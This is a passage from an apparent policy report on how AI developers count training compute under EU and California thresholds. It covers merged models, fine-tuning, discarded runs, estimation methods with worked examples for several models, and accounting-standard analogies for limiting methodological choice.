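This rule applies to the 10^25 threshold. Under the narrow definition used for the 10^23 threshold, both stages count if the provider trained the base itself, because the Commission treats the base and its later versions as one model. It is less clear whether a base from another company counts.

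The Commission also doesn't say how to count the earlier compute when a developer reuses only some of a model's weights. Suppose a developer keeps half the layers of a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses another 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training. Counting all of the earlier run gives a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, while counting half gives 8.5 × 10^24. The higher figure fits the Commission's general rule better, because the developer couldn't have trained the layers it kept without running the others too.

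### Counting shared ancestry once

Merged models often share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, makes four copies, trains each on a different subject with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and merges them. The developer has used 7 × 10^24 + 4 × (6 × 10^23) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Calculating a total of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for each copy and adding the four totals gives 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because this counts the base run four times.

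Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding the compute unique to each copy. The Commission doesn't mention shared ancestry, but its rule covers the compute used to train the weights, and the developer used the base run's compute only once. The accurate figure is therefore 9.4 × 10^24, and 3.0 × 10^25 falls outside the 30% margin around it.

A developer that averages checkpoints from a single run should also count that run's compute only once. If it averages the checkpoints at 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adding the compute used to reach each one gives 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the right figure is still 9 × 10^24. For experts built from copies of one model, the developer should count that model's training once and then add the copies' further training.

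### The largest-constituent rule

Erben and colleagues suggest a different rule for what they call bootstrapped models, which start from existing weights. For example, a developer might combine several finished models into a mixture-of-experts model. The developer would then report the largest compute figure among the constituent models instead of the sum. If ten models were each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the combined model would count as 10^25 instead of 10^26, so it would not exceed the EU's threshold.

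| Counting rule | Ten unrelated models of 10^25 | Four copies of one base |
|---|---|---|
| Largest constituent | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Each training run once | 1.0 × 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Every model's full total | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues argue that a merged model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, much like an ensemble, which sends each question to one of several separate models. They also worry that adding up the original models' compute would discourage merging, since merging two models doesn't increase capability in proportion to their combined compute.

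The comparison with an ensemble is weaker if the developer then trains the experts together, because they can learn to do things that none of the original models could. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Erben and colleagues' own advice on merging. Under that advice, a developer that averaged the weights of the ten unrelated models would add up their compute and count 10^26, but under the proposal it could count a tenth of that, 10^25, by using the same models as experts instead.

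Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that this will become common, and they would reconsider the rule if developers exploited it.

A provider in the EU can't rely on the largest-constituent rule, because the Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights. The Frontier Model Forum likewise counts all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further. Its guidance is less clear about models that a developer merges without further training, because it defines a model as something trained at least partly as a whole.

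### When a company modifies someone else's model

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, so its status depends on the figure for the original. Suppose a company uses 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount Thomson Reuters reported for Thomson-1.0-Large, to adapt an open-weight model. If the original took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 5.0 × 10^23 and the company is not a provider. Lowering the original's figure to 1.2 × 10^24 reduces the limit to 4.0 × 10^23, which makes the company a provider.

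If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model's compute | Limit for the modification | Is the company a provider at 4.6 × 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | No |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

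The fallback is normally stricter than the real limit because the original model's compute usually exceeds the threshold the fallback uses. The company therefore has a reason to make its own estimate, and it benefits if that estimate is high. For an original that really took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the highest estimate within the 30% margin is 1.7 × 10^24. That raises the limit to 5.7 × 10^23, so the company is no longer a provider. An outsider that has to guess the original's training data could defend such an estimate more easily than a developer with full logs.

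If the original model poses no systemic risk, a company that becomes a provider by modifying it has to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. If the original does pose systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

The one-third rule leaves a gap around the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's total training compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company would have to notify, because the first company's model is below the threshold and the second company added only 31% of the original compute. The gap can be larger if several companies modify the model in turn. If three companies start from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and each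 adds just under a third of the compute of the version it received, the total reaches about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" is the first one or the one each company started from.

The gap exists only between independent companies, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. A provider therefore can't use the gap by hiring a contractor for the second stage. The one-third criterion is also only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could find that a smaller modification did.

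The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. But the limit for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP of its own without becoming a provider.

Whether the company is a provider, and of how much compute, also depends on whether it has modified a model or made a new one. Suppose it turns that 4 × 10^25 FLOP model into a mixture-of-experts model with copied weights and trains it with another 10^25 FLOP. If this is a modification, the company isn't a provider, because the added compute is less than a third of the original model's. If it is a new model, the company is its provider and the cumulative total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission gives fine-tuning as an example of modification and initialisation as an example of reusing weights, but continued training fits both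 descriptions.

### A lower limit for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning count toward the compute threshold in the now-revoked US executive order once the fine-tuning exceeded 15% of the original compute, either at once or over several rounds. They were concerned that a developer could train a model below the threshold and then use fine-tuning on general data as a second round of pre-training.

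They derived the figure from published results on how prediction error falls as compute grows. The error varied by about 1% between comparable models, so they took a 2% improvement as the smallest they could reliably detect. In those results, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. By the same formula, adding the Commission's one third would reduce error by about 4%.

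A limit of 15% would cover more second rounds of training, but developers could still leave out rounds below it. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with 1.3 × 10^25 and still report 9 × 10^25, although the sum is above 10^26. The EU's cumulative total has no such exemption.

### Inherited compute in California

California's SB 53, which has no one-third rule, includes later modifications in its compute total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. A developer that builds on its own earlier model therefore has to add together the compute from each stage.

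The law is harder to apply when the earlier model came from another company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as cumulative, but notes that the law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's model of 9 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but the company could argue that it trained only the last part. A substantially modified model also requires a new transparency report, and the blog post *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether this applies when an outsider made the modification.

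SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an already covered model. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, fine-tuning apparently wouldn't have counted if the starting model was below the main threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25 without the resulting model being covered.

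### Discarded branches

Developers also train many models they never release, to test ideas or compare versions. A discarded branch whose weights and outputs nobody reuses fits the Commission's exemption for research that helped only through what people learned, although the Commission doesn't mention such branches by name. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues would also exclude them, since experiments contribute to the field rather than to one model.

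Casper and colleagues take a broad view of upstream compute and so object to leaving out discarded branches, but they concede that basic research is a grey area because its results feed into many projects. This is a serious problem for their rule, because a company that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for research that benefits six models could assign all of it to each model, a sixth to each, or none to any of them.

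Their objection is stronger when the developer made the model by training several branches. Suppose it trains a base model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, trains five branches from it on different data mixtures, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP for each, and releases the best one. Counting only the released branch gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all five gives 1.1 × 10^25, so the discretionary band is a factor of 1.4.

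The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic samples even if they are later discarded. If the same rule applied to discarded branches, it would support the higher figure, because the developer needed all five branches to find the best one. But the Commission states the rule only for data, and a provider could argue that its staff merely learned from the branches which mixture worked best. That argument is weaker if a program compared the branches and chose one. The guidelines don't make clear whether the discarded branches count.

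If training becomes unstable, a developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data. The abandoned steps are in effect a short discarded branch, and they raise a similar question. If a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP includes 6 × 10^23 FLOP of abandoned steps, leaving them out lowers the total to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### When a discarded branch comes back

Under the Commission's rule on combined weights, the compute used to train an abandoned model counts toward the total if the developer later merges that model into its main one. For example, if a developer trains its main model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later merges in an abandoned model that it trained separately with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

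The developer can use what the second model learned and stay below the threshold if it transfers text instead of weights. Suppose the second model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1 trillion tokens of private text, which the main model trains on in place of other text. The developer has to count the 2 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the text, but the second model's training is exempt because that model is now a teacher. The total is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

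A provider can merge weights from an abandoned run into a model months later, even after release, which could push the model over the threshold long after the first estimate. To notice this, the provider needs to know how much compute the abandoned run used, but the guidelines don't specifically ask providers to keep logs of such runs.

### Components the developer released itself

Casper and colleagues would still exempt open resources that a developer obtains for free. Records of how others made these resources are often unreliable, and anyone can use the resources to reach a minimum level of capability without effort. On its own, this exemption would let a developer publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource.

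They therefore suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released shortly before starting work on the new model, for example within six months. Suppose a developer openly releases a base model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the second stage starts four months after the release, but 3 × 10^24 FLOP if it starts after seven months.

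Seven months is a long wait in a fast-moving field, but a company that trains one model a year could plan for it. The developer also has some control over when a new model's development officially begins. Casper and colleagues count formal partners as a single developer to prevent companies from dividing the work between themselves.

The EU doesn't need this exception for weights, because the Commission counts them whether or not they are public. The exception would be more useful for synthetic data that a provider itself publishes.

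## How far apart the lowest and highest defensible estimates lie

For a large language model with good records, the methods that the European Commission's guidelines clearly permit can agree to within about 10% if they count the same operations. Most of the gap between the lowest and highest defensible estimates comes from assumed utilisation figures and from choices about which operations belong to the model. In a worked example below, these choices make the highest estimate about 1.7 times the lowest. For one small model in the guidelines, the two methods give estimates that differ almost tenfold.

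### The two methods compared on 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based compute estimates for 23 models from Epoch AI's database for which developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In an earlier check on a few models, Sevilla and colleagues found differences of at most a factor of 1.7 and concluded that the methods tend to agree within a factor of two.

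This limit doesn't hold for all 23 models if 1.4 is the average ratio of the higher to the lower estimate, as Erben and colleagues' calculations suggest. With that average, ratios that all fell between 1 and 2 would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. The reported standard deviation is 0.68, so the estimates for at least one model must differ by more than a factor of two.

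They also report an R² of 0.897, meaning that a line through the points accounts for about 90% of the variation between models. Because training compute varies by orders of magnitude from model to model, a high R² shows that the methods rank models in roughly the same order, but it is little evidence that they agree on a model close to a threshold.

The sample also can't show how far a developer could deliberately lower its figure. It includes only models whose developers published the inputs, and these developers had little reason to choose a method for its low result. If the published utilisation figures were MFU, the two estimates were partly the same calculation. Utilisation data are also scarce, and Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models in an analysis of what drove the growth in training compute.

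The comparison also does not measure disagreement about what to count. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data. If both estimates for a model leave out the same operations, they can match and still be far below the EU's cumulative total.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published figures on Llama 3.1 405B for both methods. Its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. The model card gives 30.84 million H100 hours. At full utilisation of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, those hours would come to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

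In the tables for this model and the next two, the status column shows whether each estimate is allowed under the European Commission's guidelines, assuming the provider has its own logs. An estimate that assumes a utilisation inconsistent with those logs is marked "unclear" if it is within the 30% margin and "forbidden" if it is not.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
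| All hours at an assumed 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| Detailed count with attention | 4.06 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| All hours at 38%, the lowest reported MFU | 4.2 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| All hours at 43%, the highest reported MFU | 4.7 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| All hours at the Commission's 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| All hours at 50% of the 8-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | Forbidden |

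The detailed count is the most accurate. It is higher than 6ND because it includes attention, and lower than the hardware-based estimates because Meta's chips probably didn't sustain the reported MFU for all 30.84 million hours. Dividing 4.06 × 10^25 by the total the chips would have reached at full utilisation gives an average utilisation of 37%. Most of the training ran at about 41%, so roughly a tenth of the hours probably went to restarts, idle chips or other work. Meta's report lists more than 400 interruptions, 148 of them from faulty chips.

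Leaving out recomputation hardly changes the estimate for this model. Meta did not recompute activations when training on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, which made up most of the run, so MFU and HFU were nearly the same.

The permitted estimates range from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25, a ratio of 1.1. Including the estimates whose status is unclear raises the ratio to 1.67, which is 50% utilisation divided by 30%. Sevilla and colleagues suggest 30% for large language models, so both ends rest on a published assumption. An outsider might reasonably guess either utilisation figure, but Meta has measured its own and has much less reason to guess.

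None of these choices would change the model's status in the EU, because even the lowest estimate is more than three times the 10^25 threshold. Only the forbidden estimate, which uses the wrong peak, would put the model above California's threshold of 10^26.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how far apart estimates can be when an outsider has to assume the utilisation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens and 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speeds. DeepSeek trained the model in several number formats, including 8-bit, so an outsider also has to decide which format's peak speed to use.

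| Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All hours at 30% of the 16-bit peak | 3.0 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | Permitted |
| All hours at the average pre-training speed | 3.4 × 10^24 | Permitted |
| All hours at 50% of the 16-bit peak | 5.0 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| All hours at 50% of the 8-bit peak | 9.9 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| 6ND with all parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | Forbidden |

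An outsider could reach 9.9 × 10^24 by combining two published recommendations. The Commission's examples assume 50% utilisation, and Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for the smallest number format if the formats can't be separated in the logs. The result is three times the active-parameter estimate and less than 1% below the EU's higher threshold. At 51% utilisation, the estimate would exceed that threshold.

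The technical report contains enough information to test that assumption. Pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 6.5 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The active-parameter formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the same number of tokens, so the average speed was about 343 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. An estimate that assumes 50% of the 8-bit peak therefore uses a speed almost three times too high.

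The average speed can be used to extend the count to the stages after pre-training, but not to check the active-parameter formula independently, because it comes from that formula. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, while the 2.788 million hours also include 119,000 for longer contexts and 5,000 for post-training. If the chips ran at the same speed in those stages, the total would be 3.4 × 10^24 instead of 3.3 × 10^24.

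The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out attention and the active parameter count may not cover the extra operations DeepSeek used to train the model to predict several tokens at once. If the true total is at least 3.5 × 10^24, an estimate of 5.0 × 10^24 is within the margin. The figures near 3.4 × 10^24 are still better supported, because they rest on DeepSeek's own token counts and hours instead of a utilisation figure taken from elsewhere.

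The hours exclude earlier research and tests of different designs, most of which the Commission also lets providers leave out. They may also exclude the time DeepSeek spent generating reasoning examples for post-training with one of its R1 models. If those examples are private, the cumulative total should include the compute used to generate them, but this would matter only if there were very many. If the R1 model also had 37 billion active parameters, it would have to generate 4.4 trillion tokens to add 10% to the total.

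### The Commission's Model H

The two methods put Model H, the last of the Commission's eight examples, on opposite sides of the lower EU threshold. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 H100 hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission doesn't name the model, but the figures match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. That model has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on selecting multilingual training data, rounds the parameter count to one billion and gets 5.4 × 10^22. Using 6ND would move Model H from the highest compute among the Commission's examples to the lowest.

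If 6ND covers everything the chips did, they averaged 50 TFLOP/s, or 5% of their peak. Even for a small model, that is far below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. The reported hours therefore probably include work that 6ND leaves out.

Distillation may explain part of this. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, removing some of its parameters, and then trained the smaller model to match the probability scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running the 8B model on all 9 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as training the student. If the 370,000 hours covered both, utilisation would be about 16%. The hours can't also have covered running the 70B teacher on every token, because that alone would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly everything the chips could do at full speed in that time.

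| Estimate for Model H, if it is Llama 3.2 1B | FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with one billion parameters | 5.4 × 10^22 | Unclear |
| 6ND with 1.23 billion parameters | 6.6 × 10^22 | Permitted |
| The same, plus running the 8B teacher | 2.1 × 10^23 | Unclear |
| All hours at 50% | 6.5 × 10^23 | Unclear |
| 6ND, plus training the original 8B model | 7.9 × 10^23 | Unclear |

The most accurate figure for the operations that trained the small model itself is 6.6 × 10^22. The Commission's estimate would be about three times too high even if the hours included running the 8B teacher. Meta could report 6.5 × 10^23 only if the chips performed at least 4.5 × 10^23 operations that count as training.

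The Commission may still be right that the model is above 10^23 FLOP. Meta built it from the weights of its own 8B model, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the two count as versions of one model, that earlier training belongs in the total and puts it above the threshold whichever method Meta uses. The guidelines don't specify whether a pruned model is a version of the original or a new model, so the result in this case depends more on which training counts than on the estimation method.

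Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The gap here is 9.9-fold, just below that threshold.

### Which choices multiply and which cancel

The band from method is the range of estimates that different methods give for the same operations. The band from scope is the range that results from including different operations. The 30% margin limits only the band from method. It keeps reports for a known total within a factor of 1.86 of one another, but a scope rule changes the total itself.

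How much two choices can change an estimate together depends on where they enter the calculation.

| Choices | Combined effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, and utilisation measured against it | Cancel | For DeepSeek-V3, 35% of the 16-bit peak equals 17% of the 8-bit peak |
| Peak, and an assumed utilisation | Multiply | Doubling the peak and raising 30% to 50% gives 3.3 times the estimate |
| Parameter count and token count | Multiply | Leaving out 10% of each lowers the estimate by 19% |
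| Switching from 6ND to a hardware-based estimate that uses MFU from 6ND | Cancels | Both give the same total |
| Recomputation and synthetic data | Add | Leaving out both removes the sum of the two amounts |

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, gives two utilisation figures that are easy to pair with the wrong peak. It reports a measured average of 558 TFLOP/s per H100, which is 56% of the data-sheet peak and 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, a practical limit for matrix multiplication on this chip. Over the stated 15,632 chip-hours, either correct pairing gives about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Combining 56% with the practical limit gives 2.5 × 10^22, while combining 70% with the data-sheet peak gives 3.9 × 10^22.

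The next example combines choices of scope and method for a dense model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose 6ND gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and attention adds 6 × 10^23. The developer recomputes all activations, which adds 2.8 × 10^24, and uses 2.0 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. Data generation is about a quarter of the 6ND figure, a ratio similar to Epoch AI's estimate for phi-4.

| What the developer reports | FLOP | Status |
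|---|---|---|
| All these operations | 1.32 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| Everything except recomputation | 1.04 × 10^25 | Permitted |
| The same, after publishing the synthetic data | 8.4 × 10^24 | Permitted |
| The 6ND figure alone, after publishing the data | 7.8 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| The 8.4 × 10^24 total divided by 1.3 | 6.5 × 10^24 | Unclear under the guidelines |

Depending on scope, the estimate ranges from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.32 × 10^25, a factor of 1.57. Using 6ND instead of counting attention adds another factor of 1.08, for a combined factor of about 1.7. Dividing the known total by 1.3, which the Act probably forbids, would widen the range to a factor of 2.0.

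Publishing the data already brings the model in this example below the threshold, so the developer doesn't need to divide by 1.3. If the developer keeps the data private, the total without recomputation is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Using 6ND would lower it to 9.8 × 10^24, although the developer knows that 6ND omits attention operations. The choice with the smallest effect in this example can therefore decide whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

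The scope band can be wider when a large teacher scores all of a small student's training data. In the earlier example of a teacher with 400 billion parameters, the band was 3.2, even without counting the teacher's training. For most large models, outsiders can't calculate the scope band because they don't know how much synthetic data the developer generated or how many training runs it discarded.

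### The band expressed in time

Compute growth offers a way to judge how much such bands matter. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5-fold growth, the time it takes compute to grow by a given factor is:

months = 12 × ln(factor) / ln(4.5)

A factor of two therefore corresponds to about five and a half months of growth. It would be six months if compute grew fourfold a year, and a little over five if it grew fivefold.

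| Source of the band | Factor | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted methods for Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Average difference between methods for 23 models | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Scope and method combined, dense example | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| A reported figure half as high | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Teacher that scores every token | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| The two methods for Model H | 9.9 | 18 |

These figures show how much later the models of a developer whose compute grows at this rate would cross a threshold if it always reported the low end instead of the high end. A large training run usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a delay of five and a half months would give the developer time to train and release another model without the duties that the higher figure would trigger.

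The delay also matters for updating thresholds. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing them twice a year and allowing for compute to double over six months. A twofold gap between the lowest and highest estimates is as large as the growth they expect between reviews. If a regulator raised the threshold based on reported figures without knowing which methods developers had used, it might mistake a change of method for a change in the models.

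Erben and colleagues are less worried about differences of this size, because compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. For instance, counting a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25 leaves it above one threshold and below the next. This is a good argument for models far from a threshold, but the estimation method can matter for models close to one. How often it does depends on how many such models there are and on what their developers disclose.

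### What developers report

Erben and colleagues say that developers rarely report training compute and often don't explain their method when they do. They add that, among developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Open models are therefore better documented than the largest closed ones.

Documents from 2025 and 2026 give different starting points for an estimate. This selection is too small and too weighted towards open models to show how common each starting point is.

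| Document or model | What its developer or the researchers state |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Active parameters and training tokens |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | Measured speed, chip-hours and utilisation against two peaks |
| Beam, 2026 | Six operations per active parameter per token, and MFU |
| A.X K2, 2026 | Active parameters and training tokens |
| Olmo 3, 2026 | Chip-hours and energy for different stages |
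| Neurograf, 2026 | Total FLOP and chip-hours |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, 2026 | Total from the Commission's hardware-based method |

Reflection AI's account of Beam is among the clearest. The company's parameter count includes the output layer but not the input embedding, which is the accurate choice. Its compute estimate leaves out recomputation and the attention term, and the company puts attention at about 2% of the total in pre-training. The company also states the peak speed it uses for MFU. These details let a reader adjust the estimate without guessing what it includes.

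A published total is harder to use when the report doesn't explain how it was calculated. Meta's Llama 3 report gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for which Meta calculated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Applying 6ND to those parameter and token counts gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The 5% gap is small, but it suggests that Meta used a slightly different formula or fitted the two counts separately.

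When developers don't publish a total, others calculate one. *UberWeb* uses 6ND for all the models in its comparison, with active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI also prefers operation counts. If it has to estimate from hardware and no utilisation is reported, it uses a figure from similar models of the same period. Public databases therefore reduce some of the variation between developers' methods, but they can't show which figure a developer would give a regulator.

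Large developers probably know more than they publish. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to carefully track its compute and efficiency, given the cost. If they are right, a company that trains near 10^25 FLOP could rarely claim that it had to assume a utilisation figure because it had no measurements.

### How many models are near a threshold

The choice of method could move a substantial share of models across the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Of the 13 models for which *UberWeb* lists training compute, five are within a factor of two of that threshold.

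| Model | 6ND estimate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| Tri-7B | 9.3 × 10^22 |
| LFM-2-2.6B | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 × 10^23 |

Halving the last three estimates would put those models below the threshold. Tri-7B is already below it, but adding 8% for attention would put it above. The researchers chose the 13 models to compare with their own small models, so the sample is not representative.

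There is no comparably precise list for the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed it on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to 2,007. They don't say how many would be only slightly above it. Epoch AI's estimates are too imprecise for counting models within a factor of two of the threshold.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 and 4 × 10^25. If each model's highest permitted estimate is b times its lowest, the share of models whose highest estimate is above 10^25 FLOP and whose lowest is at or below it is log10(b). That share is 4% when b is 1.1, 23% when b is 1.7 and 30% when b is 2.

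If 25 models had their highest estimates in that range, a band of 1.1 would affect one of them and a band of 1.7 about six. The same shares would apply to California's threshold for models between 10^26 and 10^27. The real shares would be higher if models cluster just above a threshold, which is likely if smaller runs are more common than larger ones.

If the earlier estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K3 is right, using a different permitted method could put Kimi K3 above 10^25 FLOP, even if the methods differ as little as they do for Llama 3.1 405B.

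## How accounting and other regulated fields limit the choice of method

Other fields also let companies choose among permitted methods that give different figures. Accounting standards restrict when a company may change its method, and bank regulators set a minimum for the result. Greenhouse gas accounting requires companies to report two figures, and the EU replaced its fuel consumption test for cars. Each of the four approaches removed some choices but not all.

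### Policies and estimates in accounting

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets accounting rules that companies in many countries follow. Under its *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8), a change of accounting policy has different consequences from a change of estimate.

Accounting policies are the principles and conventions a company uses to prepare its accounts. The company must apply the same policy to similar transactions and keep it from year to year. It may change a policy only if an accounting standard requires it or the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information, so a wish to show a higher profit is not enough. After a voluntary change, the company must recalculate the earlier years shown in its accounts as if it had always used the new policy. It must also explain why the new policy is better and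 disclose how much the figures changed.

Companies estimate amounts they can't observe directly, such as the yearly loss in value of a machine. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and expects it to last 10 years, so it records a cost of €10,000 a year. After four years, it learns that the machine will last another eight, so it spreads the remaining €60,000 over those years, at €7,500 a year. The company must disclose the change, but it doesn't restate the first four years, because the old estimate was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

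### Two permitted profits from the same goods

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* gives companies two formulas for the cost of interchangeable goods. Under first-in, first-out (FIFO), a company assumes that it sells its oldest goods first. Under the weighted average formula, it assigns every item the average cost.

Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at €10 each and then 100 identical ones at €14. It sells 120 lamps in the first year and the other 80 in the second, all at €20. The first year's profit is:

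FIFO: 120 × €20 − (100 × €10 + 20 × €14) = €1,120
weighted average: 120 × €20 − 120 × €12 = €960

| Formula | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | €1,120 | €480 | €1,600 |
| Weighted average | €960 | €640 | €1,600 |
| Last-in, first-out (no longer permitted) | €800 | €800 | €1,600 |

The IASB used to permit a third formula, last-in, first-out, which assumes that a company sells its newest goods first. It removed the formula because goods generally don't move through a business that way. In this example, removing it lowers the ratio of the highest to the lowest first-year profit from 1.4 to 1.17.

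Total profit over the two years is the same under every formula, because a lower profit in the first year leads to a higher one in the second. Restatement prevents a company from reporting each year under whichever formula gives the higher profit. If the shop used FIFO in the first year and then switched to the weighted average without restating, it would report €1,120 followed by €640, which is €160 more than it earned. Under IAS 8, it has to restate the first year's profit as €960. An earlier version of the standard also let companies leave the first year unchanged and make the correction in the current year's profit, which would have been €480 here, but the IASB removed that option too.

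Companies must use the same formula for all goods of a similar nature and use, even if the goods are in different locations or subject to different local tax rules. They also can't track the cost of each lamp separately, because they might then choose which lamps to sell in order to obtain what the IASB calls "predetermined effects on profit or loss".

These rules let a shop choose its first formula from those permitted, so two shops with identical sales can still report different profits. Readers can at least see why, since each shop has to disclose its formula. The main burden of the consistency rule is keeping records good enough to recalculate earlier years. A company doesn't have to restate a year if it still can't after making every reasonable effort.

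### How these rules would apply to compute

If a regulator applied IAS 8's distinction to training compute, many changes of method would count as changes of estimate, because the IASB puts new inputs and new measurement techniques in that category. Lowering an assumed utilisation from 50% to 40% changes an input, and switching from a hardware-based to an architecture-based estimate of the same operations would probably count as a new technique. The developer would not have to restate earlier figures for either change.

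Leaving out recomputation is more like a change of policy than a change of estimate, because it changes what the figure measures. When the distinction is unclear, companies treat the change as a change of estimate. A rule copied from IAS 8 would therefore place stricter controls over the scope of a compute figure than over the choice of formula.

Two less prominent rules in IAS 8 apply more directly. A company can't make up for an inappropriate accounting policy by disclosing it. It also can't depart from the standards to achieve a particular presentation, even if the effect is too small to matter to readers. A version of the second rule for compute would expressly forbid dividing a known total by 1.3 to get below a threshold.

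### One portfolio and 17 banks

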